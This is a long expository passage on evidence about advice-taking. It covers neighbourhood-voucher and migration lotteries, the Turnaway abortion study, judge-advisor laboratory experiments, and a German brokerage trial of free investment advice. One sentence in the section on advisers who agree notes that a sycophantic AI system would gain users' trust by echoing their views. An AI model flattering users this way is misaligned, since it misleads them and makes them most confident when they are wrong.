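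The measured effects on children depended on how long researchers waited. *Long-Term Neighborhood Effects on Low-Income Families* reports no detectable effect on young people's schooling after 10 to 15 years. Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, used tax records to follow the children into their twenties. Among children under 13 at the time of the lottery, those whose families won the restricted voucher had incomes $1,624 a year higher than those whose families lost. For those whose families moved with the voucher, the estimated gain was $3,477, or 31%. Children who were 13 to 18 at the time had incomes $967 lower if their families won, though most of the differences for this age group could be due to chance. Chetty and colleagues suggest that the move disrupted teenagers' lives and left them too few years to benefit from the new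 neighbourhood.

There are two reasons to take the split by age seriously, even though it was made after the experiment and some subgroup will often show an effect by chance. Chetty and colleagues had predicted this pattern from a separate study of more than five million families, and the gains for younger children held up in a test that allowed for the main subgroups researchers had examined. When they used only data up to 2008 and did not split the children by age, they found no effect, so a mother in 2008 could not have learned from the best experiment on the subject whether moving had helped her children financially.

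A finding of "no detectable effect" doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter. In the tax records, the best estimate for adults who moved with the restricted voucher is a 4.7% fall in earnings, but the confidence interval extends to a 12% rise, which many people would consider a good reason to move.

### Emigrating from Tonga to New Zealand

In 2002 New Zealand began offering 250 extra immigration places a year to people from Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, and chose among applicants by lottery. Applicants had about a 10% chance of winning. Winners then had six months to get a full-time job offer in New Zealand.

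Stillman, Gibson and colleagues (2012), in *Miserable Migrants?*, interviewed 101 households that had emigrated after winning and 124 that had lost. They also interviewed 29 winning households that were still in Tonga, and used the instrumental-variable method to allow for them. The first interviews took place in 2005, when the migrants had been in New Zealand for 11 months on average, and the second in 2008, nearly three years later. By 2008 emigrating had raised household income to roughly four times what it would otherwise have been. The effects on how people felt went in several directions:

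| Measure in 2008 | Average among ballot losers | Estimated effect of emigrating (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly wage, NZ$ | 105 | +406 (36) |
| Happiness, 1 to 5 | 4.33 | −0.67 (0.11) |
| Other mental health, 4 to 20 | 12.54 | +3.17 (0.4) |
| Ladder from poorest to richest, 1 to 10 | 6.13 | +0.04 (0.15) |
| Ladder of respect, 1 to 10 | 6.76 | −0.94 (0.19) |
| Whether income meets needs, 1 to 4 | 2.21 | +0.25 (0.11) |

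The happiness question asked how much of the past month the person had been happy. The four other mental-health questions from the same questionnaire asked about feeling calm, cheerful, downhearted and nervous. Emigrating made people less happy but improved their mental health on these closely related questions. Each effect is about six or more times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation for the disagreement.

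Lost status probably explains some of it. Many of the migrants had been nurses, teachers or public servants, and their pay had put them at the 73rd percentile of earnings in Tonga. In New Zealand they started as farmhands, cleaners and labourers, earning about three-quarters of the median wage. That drop could easily make someone feel less respected, and perhaps less happy, but it doesn't readily explain why the same person would be calmer or less downhearted.

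In 2005 emigrating had no clear effect on happiness, so a researcher who stopped after the first year would have missed the later fall in happiness. The mental-health benefit grew from 1.8 points in 2005 to 3.2 in 2008, but the migrants' own mental health did not improve. Adding each estimate to the losers' average gives the migrants a score of about 16.8 in 2005 and 15.7 in 2008. The benefit grew because the losers' average fell further, from 15.0 to 12.5, as Tonga went into recession. These figures are rough because some people dropped out between the surveys. A migrant who compared her own mood in the two years might have concluded that emigrating was making her worse, though by these figures she would have felt worse still if she had stayed.

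Stillman and colleagues also asked the migrants where they had stood on the two ladders when they last lived in Tonga. Both men and women reported rising about 0.7 of a rung on the ladder from poorest to richest. On the ladder of respect, men reported rising two-thirds of a rung and women reported almost no change. Yet the comparison with ballot losers shows no gain in wealth ranking and a loss of nearly a full rung in respect.

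Stillman and colleagues suspect that, after moving to New Zealand, the migrants remembered life in Tonga as poorer and humbler than it had felt at the time, and so rated their old position lower on the ladder. The researchers conclude that questions about the past may be an unreliable guide to how well-being has changed.

That is plausible for respect, because the migrants' jobs had dropped in rank. It is less convincing for wealth, because their incomes had roughly quadrupled and those who said they had become richer were correct. The comparison with ballot losers probably didn't show this because the two groups used the scale differently, which a ballot can't prevent. People judge themselves against their neighbours, and the sixth rung in New Zealand is much richer than the sixth rung in Tonga.

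The sample is the study's main weakness. In 2008 the researchers found 89 of the 101 migrant households again, but only 75 of the 124 ballot losers. The winners they interviewed were also more likely than the losers to have had a job beforehand (81% against 57%). Adjusting for these differences barely changed the results, but it could not correct for unmeasured ones.

### Women on either side of an abortion limit

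Researchers cannot ethically assign abortions at random, but facilities provide them only up to a certain point in pregnancy. The Turnaway Study, which researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, ran at 30 US facilities, recruited women on both sides of those limits between 2008 and 2010. *The effect of abortion on having and achieving aspirational one-year plans* describes the main comparison, between women who were turned away because they were up to three weeks past the limit and women who had an abortion up to two weeks before it. The researchers interviewed them by telephone about a week later and then every six months for five years.

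The final sample included 413 women who had an abortion near the limit and 210 whom a facility turned away. According to *Perceived stress and emotional social support among women*, 146 of the 210 raised the child, 15 placed the baby for adoption, 44 had an abortion elsewhere, and five had a miscarriage or stillbirth. A limit is a weaker basis for comparison than a lottery, because women who seek an abortion later may differ from those who seek one earlier. The women who raised the child were on average about a year and a half younger than those who had an abortion near the limit.

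A week after seeking an abortion, 41% of the women who had one near the gestational limit reported regret, as did 50% of those turned away by a facility. The difference in relief was much larger, with 90% of the first group and 49% of the second reporting it. These figures come from the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights.

In *Decision Rightness and Emotional Responses to Abortion in the United States*, Rocca, Kimport and colleagues (2015) used a statistical model to estimate that women who had an abortion were more than 99% likely to call it the right decision at every point over three years. The Day's *Study*, a newspaper report on the five-year results, gives 95% shortly after the abortion and 99% at five years. Rocca pointed out to reporters that a woman can feel regret about something and still believe it was right for her. An evaluator who asked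 about regret would get very different answers from one who asked whether the decision was right.

Women whom a facility had turned away also became less likely to want a different outcome. In the Turnaway Study, 65% still wished a week later that they had been able to have the abortion, compared with 12% after the birth and 4% by five years. Dropout can't explain so large a change. Even if half the women had left the study, all of them from the 65%, 30% of those remaining would still have wished for the abortion if no one had changed her mind.

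So after five years, nearly all the women in both groups accepted what had happened. That does not show whether one outcome was better for them than the other. The researchers found that being unable to get an abortion had harmed women's finances and physical health, though it had no lasting effect on their mental health. The two groups also answered different questions. Once a child is born, a mother who wishes she had had an abortion is wishing that her child did not exist. She may reject that thought and still believe her life would have been easier.

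Critics have concentrated on who took part. Only 37.5% of the women whom researchers approached agreed to join, and *The abortion and mental health controversy* adds that 15% of those dropped out before the first interview, leaving about 32% of the women approached. If 99% of the women who remained thought their abortion was the right decision, but only 80% of the others did, the figure for all the women approached would be 86%. Newser's *5 years later* mentions the same objection from an anti-abortion activist and the researchers' reply, in which they stressed that abortion is a stigmatised subject.

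*Does abortion reduce self-esteem and life satisfaction?* reports that women on either side of the limit were equally likely to take part, and that 72% of the sample were still answering after two and a half years. Those who left had started with about the same self-esteem and life satisfaction as those who stayed. This is somewhat reassuring, but comparing starting scores can't detect women who began to feel worse later and then stopped answering. A similar study in Nepal, *Access to abortion and subsequent fertility preferences and reproductive outcomes in Nepal*, kept more of its participants, losing touch with only 11% of 1,742 women over an average of nearly five years.

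*The abortion and mental health controversy* also raises the possibility that women deny or rationalise their distress. If so, the 99% is too high. But the same argument applies to women who gave birth and later said they no longer wished for an abortion, and no survey could rule out denial or rationalisation in either group.

The study is also poor evidence about what an undecided woman should do, since everyone in it had already decided to seek an abortion. Rocca and colleagues found that women who had struggled more with the decision were less likely to say afterwards that it had been right. Advice would have been most likely to sway these women.

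### What people expected

People may accept outcomes they once dreaded because they adapt faster than they expect. Odermatt and Stutzer (2019), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, tested this with the German household survey that Kaiser and colleagues used. For some years, respondents were asked how satisfied they were with their lives and how satisfied they expected to be in five years. People who had recently married overestimated how satisfied they would be, while people who had recently lost a spouse underestimated it. Odermatt and Stutzer think this is at least partly because people don't foresee how much they will adapt.

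A couple can be less happy than they hoped and still be happier than they would have been apart, so this doesn't mean that marrying was a mistake. People also made these forecasts after the wedding, so we can't use them to judge how well people predict when they are still deciding. Because the question was about life as a whole, someone who fell ill in the third year would count as having predicted badly.

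Carlson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Using emotion to guide decisions*, studied medical students' short-term forecasts of how they would feel after learning where they would train. In their final year, American medical students rank the hospital training programmes they would like to join, and a central service matches each student to one, which the student must attend. About a week before the results, 178 students at a Californian university predicted how they would feel on an evening in the week after hearing. They predicted the intensity of their happiness well, forecasting 7.64 on a nine-point scale and later reporting 7.53. But they expected to spend 69% of that day in a happy mood and actually spent 62%.

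Three months into the training, students who had got a lower choice were no less satisfied with their programme than those who had got their first, once the researchers adjusted for how accurately each student had predicted their feelings. Adaptation could explain this, but students also probably ranked only programmes they thought acceptable, and those programmes may have differed little. The adjustment may also have removed part of the effect of missing out, because students who got a lower choice had predicted their feelings less accurately, and those who predicted the intensity of their feelings less accurately tended to be less satisfied.

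### Whether people endorse whatever happens to them

People can evidently tell good outcomes from bad ones, at least early on. In Levitt's experiment, those who made a change were much more likely to call their decision correct than those who didn't, at least on the important questions. If people simply endorsed whatever happened, the two groups would have been equally likely to say so. The women in the Turnaway Study also differed sharply in how relieved they felt after a week.

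The near-unanimous acceptance came later and followed an outcome that nobody could reverse. The irreversibility may help explain the acceptance. Someone who stayed in a bad job after tossing tails could still quit, so admitting that staying was wrong might help her, whereas a mother of a four-year-old has little to gain from deciding that she should not have had the child. None of these studies tested this explanation, and it is hard to separate the effects of time and irreversibility in them.

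A high rate of endorsement means little until we know how people with the opposite outcome answer. If 99% of those who took some advice are glad they did, and 96% of those who couldn't take it are glad they didn't, their answers give almost no reason to prefer the advice. The Turnaway researchers could compare the two groups because they followed both women who had abortions and women whom clinics turned away for being past the gestational limit. A company can't make this comparison if it surveys only the people who followed its advice.

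## Laboratory experiments on how much people heed advice and whose advice they prefer

Advice is supposed to be informative, unlike Levitt's coin or New Zealand's migration lottery, so people have to decide how far to trust it. Psychologists have mostly studied that decision in the laboratory, using questions about dates, prices and distances. These have right answers, so researchers can work out whether people would have done better by following the advice more closely.

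### Asking the same question twice

Most of this research uses the judge-advisor experiment. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a typical one with 30 Israeli undergraduates. Each student acted as a judge and estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. A computer then repeated each question, showing the student's first estimate beside one from an "adviser", which it had drawn at random from 50 answers by earlier students. The student then gave a final estimate. Students did not learn the right answers during the experiment, and they earned a bonus of one shekel, about 30 US cents, for each final estimate with a better than average score.

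The weight of advice is the share of the distance towards the adviser that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 100, hears advice of 160 and settles on 120 has moved 20 of a possible 60, so the weight on the advice is 0.33. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 100 and 1 if she had switched to 160. If the truth is 140, her final answer is off by 20, while the average of the two estimates, 130, would have been off by 10.

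Averaging helps here because the truth lies between the two estimates, so their errors partly cancel. If the truth were 200, the estimates would miss by 100 and 40, and their average would miss by 70, the same as the judge's expected error from picking one of the two at random. In the long run, averaging never does worse than picking at random, and it does better whenever the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth.

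One person is often better at the task than the other. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, worked out what weight the advice then deserves, assuming that both people's errors are independent and centre on the truth. If σ_J² is the variance of the judge's errors and σ_A² the variance of the adviser's, the best weight of advice is

σ_J² / (σ_J² + σ_A²)

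If the judge and the adviser are equally accurate, their estimates should get equal weight. If the judge's error variance is three times the adviser's, the advice should get a weight of 75%. Even a fairly weak adviser is worth hearing, because averaging the two estimates works better than ignoring the advice unless the adviser's error variance is more than three times the judge's.

### How far people move

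Yaniv's students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5. They were no better at the task than their advisers. Using the true dates, Yaniv calculated that the best weight would have averaged 0.44. Giving advice less weight than accuracy would warrant is called egocentric discounting. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) had already reported it from similar experiments.

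The students lost surprisingly little accuracy by discounting advice. Seeing one guess from a fellow student reduced their average error from 56.2 years to 44.8, a fall of about a fifth. If they had raised every weight by the missing 0.17, the error would have fallen by only another 3 to 6%, which is within the range of chance. Bednarik and Schultze's assumptions help to explain this, because under them the first part of the move towards the adviser reduces error the most. When two people are equally good, averaging their guesses halves the error variance, and a weight of 0.27 on the advice already reduces it by 39%.

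Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The average weight given to advice was 0.39, with a confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42. The true figure may be a little lower, because they found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished. Researchers also usually score a judge who moves away from the advice as 0, which raises the average.

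An average below 0.5 doesn't prove that people gave the advice too little weight. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter that reviews these experiments, notes that 0.5 is the right weight only when the advice is exactly as reliable as the judge's own estimate, and that many studies don't report enough information to calculate the right weight. Yaniv calculated it, so his small experiment is more informative on this point than many larger ones.

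People give more weight to advice when the adviser is described as more competent. Bailey and colleagues found average weights of 32% for advisers whose description suggested low quality, 37% for neutral descriptions and 48% for high quality. The ideal weight is half for a peer and more than half for a real expert. If the experts in these studies had a third of the judges' error variance, their ideal weight would be 75%, and 48% would fall 27 points short of it, compared with a shortfall of 13 points for a peer given 37%.

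Bailey and colleagues conclude that an adviser's apparent quality influences people and that actual accuracy has no separate effect. The evidence for the second conclusion is thin, because they could code actual accuracy for only 35% of the results and so left it out of the analysis that compared the different influences.

### What an average weight hides

An average of 0.39 could mean that everyone moves 39% of the way toward the advice, or that 39 people in 100 adopt it completely and the other 61 ignore it. These two patterns affect accuracy very differently. The invented figures below assume that judge and adviser are equally accurate, that their errors are independent, and that judges who pick one estimate outright can't tell which is better.

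| What 100 judges do | Average weight | Error variance left after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 move 39% of the way | 0.39 | 52% |
| 40 ignore it, 10 adopt it, 50 move 58% of the way | 0.39 | 76% |
| 61 ignore it, 39 adopt it | 0.39 | 100% |

In the top row, people get almost the whole benefit of averaging, so their discounting does little harm. In the bottom row, they get no benefit, because each still ends up with one person's estimate.

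According to Bednarik and Schultze, judges in four experiments by Soll and Larrick (2009) chose either their own estimate or the adviser's outright in close to half of all cases, averaged the two in about a fifth, and settled on some other compromise in the rest. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed several studies and found the same three clusters in each: people who decline the advice, those who adopt it and those who compromise.

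Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied this idea to more than 100,000 judgements from 49 studies. Their model first estimates how often people decline, adopt or compromise, and then how far those who compromise move towards the advice. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But studies and individuals varied a great deal, and in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised.

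Separating the stages of advice taking shows which behaviour changed when the average weight on advice changes. In *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, Chinese participants took more advice than Germans because more of them averaged it with their own estimates, though they still used it too little. If the advice is bad, the average can also hide serious harm. An adviser who moves everyone a tenth of the way toward the advice has an average weight of 0.1, and so does one who completely convinces one person in ten, but the second may do that person serious harm.

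### When there is money at stake

A few shekels is a weak incentive, and answering a trivia question badly has no consequences. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) studies contestants on *Alle mot 1*, a Norwegian television show whose format happens to match the laboratory procedure. A contestant estimates an unusual quantity, such as how many metres a cow walks in 24 hours, and wins the round if her answer is closer than that of the average viewer playing along on an app. Three times per show, she can ask for advice before finalising her estimate: once from friends or family, once from celebrities in the studio, and once from her home town, whose average answer she receives. The last round decides whether she takes any money home, and by then the average prize was about a month's salary.

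The 49 contestants gave advice an average weight of 0.58, more than they gave their own estimates. They adopted the advice completely 22% of the time and rejected it completely 12% of the time. In the laboratory studies that Løhre and Halkjelsvik use for comparison, people rejected advice completely much more often (25 to 60% of the time) and adopted it completely less often (2 to 13%).

The difficulty of the questions seems a better explanation than money or politeness for why the contestants discounted advice relatively little. People in laboratory studies also discount advice less when the task is hard, for instance when they have to guess someone's weight from a blurred photograph. Contestants playing for more money in the final round gave no more weight to advice than those playing for less, although with only about 40 contestants in that comparison, a moderate relationship could have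 gone unnoticed. If politeness were the reason, contestants should have given more weight to family and friends, whose guesses are awkward to reject on television, than to the home-town average. They gave family and friends a weight of 0.53 and the home-town average 0.61, a difference that could be chance but gives no support to politeness.

Taking advice barely improved the contestants' accuracy. Their final estimates missed by an average of 22% of the answer scale. They would also have missed by 22% if they had ignored the advice, and by 21% if they had always averaged it with their own estimates. Contestants and advisers tended to err in the same direction, with errors on opposite sides of the truth in only 30 of 147 cases. Yaniv's students gave advice half as much weight but benefited much more from it. How closely people follow advice is therefore a poor guide to whether it helped them.

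Advice can also help in a way that the weight does not measure. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, report three experiments in which people who had received advice, especially good advice, made better *first* estimates on later problems of the same type. Someone could leave her estimate unchanged and still learn from the advice what a sensible answer looks like.

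### Is it reasonable to favour one's own opinion?

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but can't see the adviser's. Some of his results fit this explanation. Students who did better on the first round gave the advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for those who did worse, presumably because they could think of more evidence for their answers. It was sensible for the students who did better to discount the advice more.

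But having reasons for a guess justifies trusting it only if those reasons make it more accurate. Yaniv's judges were off by an average of 56 years, and their advisers by 50. The judges' private reasons had not made them more accurate than strangers, who presumably had reasons of their own.

People also combine estimates better when none of them is their own. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's estimates, even though they had received identical feedback about past accuracy. They were able to average, but something about having their own estimate involved kept them from doing it.

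*Context of advice* describes an experiment by Trouche and colleagues which suggests that believing an estimate is their own may be enough to make people favour it. The experimenters secretly swapped the two numbers, so that participants saw the adviser's estimate as their own and vice versa. Participants then discounted the estimate that they had really made. If they had been relying on their original reasons, they should have favoured it. Perhaps people can come up with reasons for whatever number they believe is theirs, in which case access to reasons still contributes to the discounting but doesn't justify it.

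Another defence of this caution is that advisers may have selfish motives. The advisers in these experiments were students with nothing to gain from misleading anyone, but outside the laboratory people also get advice from those who may have something to gain, such as estate agents, in-laws or colleagues competing for the same promotion. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, another chapter of the same thesis, argues that participants bring habits from everyday life, where too much trust can have very bad results. *Decision-making for a social world*, a blog commentary from Cognition and Culture, makes an evolutionary version of the argument, that our own minds work for our own good while other people may try to mislead us. Yaniv and Kleinberger's finding that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one would fit such caution.

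This defence explains why people might discount advice from honest strangers, but it doesn't make their laboratory answers any more accurate. People are also not especially good at judging which advice to distrust. When Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) told judges that an estimate came from a random number generator, the judges gave it about as much weight as advice from a person without notable expertise, though it deserved none. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2012), writing about advisers with conflicts of interest, likewise note that even clearly biased advice often sways people, while some recipients discount it too much.

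A dishonest adviser can also easily get round a uniform discount. Suppose a buyer thinks a house is worth £300,000 and moves 40% of the way towards any figure she hears. An agent who wants her to believe £340,000 only has to say £400,000. She would be better protected if she gave less weight to claims further from her own view.

### Advice that agrees

Yaniv tested whether people do this in a second experiment, with 48 students. The computer chose advice that was near the judge's own estimate (24 years away on average), at an intermediate distance (50 years) or far from it (94 years). These were the average weights:

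| Judges | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| More knowledgeable half | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Less knowledgeable half | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The knowledgeable students gave advice less weight the further it was from their own view, but distant advice still shifted their answers roughly twice as far as close advice. They moved about a third of the way toward advice that was 24 years from their own answer, a shift of about 8 years, and 17% of the way toward advice that was 94 years away, a shift of about 16 years.

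Discounting distant advice makes sense for someone who knows the subject. These students' initial estimates were off by 35 years on average, so an adviser who disagreed with them by 94 years was probably further from the truth than they were. The less knowledgeable students had less reason to assume this, and they showed no clear pattern. But in a third experiment, where Yaniv controlled whether the advice pointed towards the truth, the knowledgeable students gave less weight to distant advice even when it would have helped. They gave it a weight of 0.27, compared with 0.33 for helpful advice close to their own estimate.

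Other researchers have got different results. *Context of advice* cites Hütter and Ache (2016), who found that people gave *more* weight to advice far from their own estimate, and others who found that people respond most to advice at a moderate distance. Himmelstein also found that moderate distance had the most influence when he reanalysed an experiment in which judges estimated the distances between European capitals. They discounted advice that was very similar to their own estimate as well as advice that was very different.

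In the studies that found that people give little weight to very similar advice, close agreement left their estimates more or less unchanged but made them more confident. The low weight therefore doesn't mean that people dislike hearing such advice. The weight of advice doesn't capture the gain in confidence. It also can't be calculated when the adviser names exactly the judge's own number, because the formula then divides by zero, and Løhre and Halkjelsvik had to drop three such cases from the game show. Researchers have to measure confidence or trust to find out how much people value agreement.

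People with several advisers can pick the ones who agree with them. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky showed 170 students two, four or eight other people's estimates at once. The students relied on the estimates nearest their own and largely ignored the distant ones, which the paper calls egocentric trimming. Dropping outliers is a good idea, but the students would have gained more by dropping the estimates furthest from the group's consensus. For example, if a student's estimate is 1900 and her four advisers' estimates are 1840, 1850, 1860 and 1890, she will be inclined to drop 1840, even though her own estimate is the furthest from the median of the five, 1860.

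Agreement can also determine whom people trust. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people who never learn the right answers judge an adviser by how often he agrees with them, and give agreement more weight when they feel sure of their own view. This can work well. Suppose a person answers a long series of yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time, while adviser A is right 80% of the time and adviser B 60%, all independently. She will agree with A on 62% of the questions (0.7 × 0.8 when both are right, plus 0.3 × 0.2 when both are wrong) and with B on 54%, so she can tell that A is better without seeing any answers. If she counts only the questions on which she is confident, and is right on 90% of those, she will agree with A on 74% and B on 58%, which doubles the gap between them.

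This may be how Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants gave better advisers more influence even without feedback, though feedback made the difference larger.

The method fails when an adviser's errors are not independent of the judge's. Suppose adviser C has no opinions of his own and repeats the judge's answer 95% of the time. C is right on only 68% of the questions, well behind A, but he agrees with the judge far more often than A does, so she will trust him most. He will also be most convincing when she is confident and wrong. A sycophantic AI system would gain trust in much the same way, and so could a sincere friend who reads the same newspapers as the judge and may therefore make the same mistakes.

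Feedback would expose C within a few dozen questions. But people get very little feedback on personal matters, so they may have to rely mostly on agreement. Other cues can mislead them too. According to *Trust is a two-way street*, people heed an adviser more after the adviser has shown trust in them, though such trust normally has no bearing on whether the advice is accurate.

### Choosing when to ask

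In most of these experiments, the advice appears on the screen without participants asking for it. When people have to ask, they do so mainly when they feel unsure or have a lot to lose. None of the game-show contestants in the last four seasons used advice in the opening round, but 85% used it in each of the final two rounds. In a laboratory task that *Context of advice* reviews, participants asked for advice less often when they thought they were performing well. People who ask only when they feel unsure save effort, but they miss the chance to correct mistakes they are confident about.

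People are willing to look at advice they don't then use. In *Seeking advice*, Hütter and Ache let people who were estimating the calories in food see as many other estimates as they liked. Participants looked at many, but the estimates had little influence on their answers. Paying for advice seems to make people use it more. In experiments by Gino (2008), people gave more weight to advice they had paid for than to the same advice when it was free.

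These experiments are less informative about whether people look for advisers who will agree with them, because the judges usually couldn't tell beforehand what an adviser would say. People can often predict what their friends will say. Even someone who can't could keep asking friends until she hears what she wants. If each friend independently has a 50% chance of agreeing with her, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the first three will. The friend who finally agrees may then appear to have had great influence on her decision when he had no effect on it.

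### Advice from algorithms

Studies of whether people favor human or machine advice have produced conflicting results. Önkal and colleagues (2009) asked people to forecast share prices and gave everyone identical advice. Participants gave it less weight when they were told it came from a statistical model than when they were told it came from a human expert. Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite research by Logg and colleagues (2019) that found a preference for algorithms. At the symposium where Helmer and colleagues presented their meta-analysis, another team also reported that people welcomed algorithmic advice, alone or combined with human advice.

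The reputation of the particular algorithm may explain some of the disagreement. Pálfi and colleagues (2022) asked general practitioners to estimate the risk of cancer in realistic descriptions of patients with possible symptoms, before and after seeing the output of a validated cancer-risk algorithm. The doctors gave the algorithm an average weight of 0.54, well above the usual laboratory figure, and they had good reason to listen to a validated tool. But the patients were hypothetical, and Løhre and Halkjelsvik mention no comparison with a human adviser, so the result doesn't show that doctors prefer algorithms to colleagues.

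A positive weight on a machine's advice doesn't show that people trust the machine either, because people also moved their answers towards numbers from a random number generator. They may find it hard to disregard a number once they have seen it.

The share-price model and the cancer calculator each supplied a number, while a language model also gives reasons, answers follow-up questions and adapts to what the user has told it. If people discount advice because they can't see the reasons behind it, they should discount a language model's advice less. Some experiments with human advice support this. Judges gave advice more weight after thinking of reasons why it might be right, and pairs who discussed their estimates discounted less than usual. But a language model can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer, so giving its advice more weight might make people less accurate.

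To isolate how the supposed source of advice affects how much people heed it, an experimenter could record people's first answers, show everyone the same advice attributed to either a human or a language model, and then record their final answers. To measure the effect of the reasons given in the advice, she would also have to show some people the recommendation without reasons.

### From dates and distances to personal dilemmas

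A woman deciding whether to leave her husband has only two options, so she can't move 39% of the way towards her sister's opinion. For such a decision, the nearest equivalent to the weight of advice is the change in the share of people who choose an option when an adviser recommends it. By that measure, Levitt's coin toss changed about 11 in every 100 important decisions.

The case for averaging opinions applies only partly to personal decisions, because it assumes a correct answer around which people's errors vary. If the sisters disagree because one values security and the other independence, neither is making an error that the other could cancel. But personal decisions also involve forecasts, such as how long it will take to find a flat or how the children will be in a year. A second opinion should improve those forecasts for the same reason it helped Yaniv's students, provided the sisters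 don't tend to make the same errors.

Bailey and colleagues report that people with no useful information about the adviser gave more weight to advice on subjective or uncertain questions (55%) than on questions with a definite answer (35%). The subjective or uncertain questions included forecasting coffee sales and rating doctors, which are very different from deciding whether to marry. The advisers were also unlike the people most of us consult. In 111 of the 129 samples, judges dealt with them through a computer, and *Context of advice* reports finding no experiment of this kind that compared friends' advice with similar advice from other people.

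Advice from friends may deserve more weight than advice from strangers. Williams, a legal scholar, argues that friends and family see our situation far more clearly than we do, because the biases that distort our own choices don't affect the advice we give to others. But a friend may have interests of her own, such as not wanting you to move away.

Yaniv's one example from personal life is Kessler's 1989 review of genetic counselling, which concluded that counselling did not dramatically change people's decisions about having children. Their intentions beforehand were the best predictor of their decisions afterwards. Yaniv treats this as discounting of professional advice, but genetic counsellors traditionally try to inform their clients without recommending a choice. A couple who kept to their plans may therefore have taken in everything the counsellor told them.

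The laboratory average of 39% cannot be compared with the 75% of participants in a British trial who said they had followed GPT-4o's personal advice. The 39% is a distance that researchers measured on a numerical scale, while the 75% is a share of people reporting their own behaviour, some of whom may have been planning to do the same thing anyway.

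## Field trials of advice on investing, job search, business and diet

Outside the laboratory, advice can fail in three ways. People may turn it down without hearing it, hear it but not act on it, or act on it and end up no better off.

If advice has no effect on people who don't follow it, its intention-to-treat effect is a simple product:

average effect on everyone offered it = share who take it up × share of those who follow it × average benefit of following it

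Suppose half the people offered career advice take it up, a fifth of those follow it, and following it raises their income by £2,000 a year. The average gain across everyone offered the advice is £200 a year. Advice that raised income by only £200 a year would produce the same average if everyone followed it. So an adviser can't tell from the average alone whether to improve the advice or to find a better way of getting people to use it.

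### Free advice that few investors wanted

In 2009 a large German brokerage offered free investment advice to about 8,000 randomly chosen active clients. Small investors tend to own too few different investments, and too many from their own country, which exposes them to risks they could avoid by diversifying. Professional advice often makes things worse, because many advisers earn commission on what they sell. In *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?*, Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues (2012) used the brokerage's offer to study what happens when an adviser has no such conflict of interest.

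A commercial computer program produced the recommendations, and the brokerage charged no fees or commission during the trial. *Good Financial Advice* (2011), the researchers' own summary of the study, reports that a typical client held 52% of the portfolio in German shares. The advice would have cut that to 31% and put much more of the money into index funds, which spread it across a whole market. The brokerage emailed each client about the offer and telephoned those who didn't reply.

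About 5% of the clients accepted the offer. LeCompte's *Impact of Free, Unbiased Investing Advice*, an investment website's summary of an early draft, gives the number of clients as 8,195, so roughly 410 accepted. With a sample that large, the rate among all the brokerage's active clients was probably within half a percentage point of 5%. Most of those who accepted followed none of the recommendations. More than a third acted against them, buying investments that weren't recommended and selling ones they had been advised to keep.

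Even good advice can do little under these conditions, as a hypothetical calculation shows. If a quarter of the 410 had followed the advice and each had eliminated a third of their avoidable risk, only 1 in 80 of the clients who received the offer would have benefited. Avoidable risk among all 8,195 would have fallen by about 0.4%, which hardly any trial could detect. When only 1 person in 80 follows advice, a trial needs 6,400 times as many participants to detect the benefit as it would if everyone followed it.

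*Good Financial Advice* reports that the advice helped the people who followed it. Their portfolios became more efficient on average, meaning that they carried less avoidable risk for their expected return, and the least sophisticated investors improved most. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on take-up, because clients chose whether to follow the advice. The researchers compared changes over time, which removes the influence of stable differences such as age, but not of a recent change in motivation. A client who had just decided to take her savings seriously might have accepted the offer and followed the advice, but she might also have diversified her portfolio that year without it.

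Efficiency is also a prediction about risk rather than a record of money earned, so a client who followed the advice perfectly could still have earned less than her neighbour over the ten months the researchers tracked. It is probably a better measure than actual returns, since luck dominates the returns of any single year. But using it makes the measured benefit of following the advice depend on financial theory as well as observation.

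The trial doesn't show why 95% of clients declined the offer. They declined before seeing any recommendations, so they can't have been reacting to the content. German investors don't seem to dislike advice in general, since more than 80% of those in a survey cited by *Good Financial Advice* claimed to consult an adviser before investing. But this brokerage had only just begun to offer advice, and people who choose a broker without advisers may prefer to make their own decisions. Some clients may also have taken the free offer and follow-up call for a sales pitch.

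Egocentric discounting may explain why some clients accepted and then did nothing, but so may the effort involved. Following the advice in full meant replacing 75% of the average portfolio. These clients already replaced about 70% of their holdings every year, so they weren't generally reluctant to trade. But making so many changes at once is harder than making the same number over a year as ideas occur to you.

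Clients who accepted were more often male, older, wealthier and better informed about finance than those who declined. Clients with the worst past results were less likely to accept. The advice therefore tended not to reach the clients who had most to gain, and a satisfaction survey of its users would not have revealed this, because it would have left out everyone who declined.

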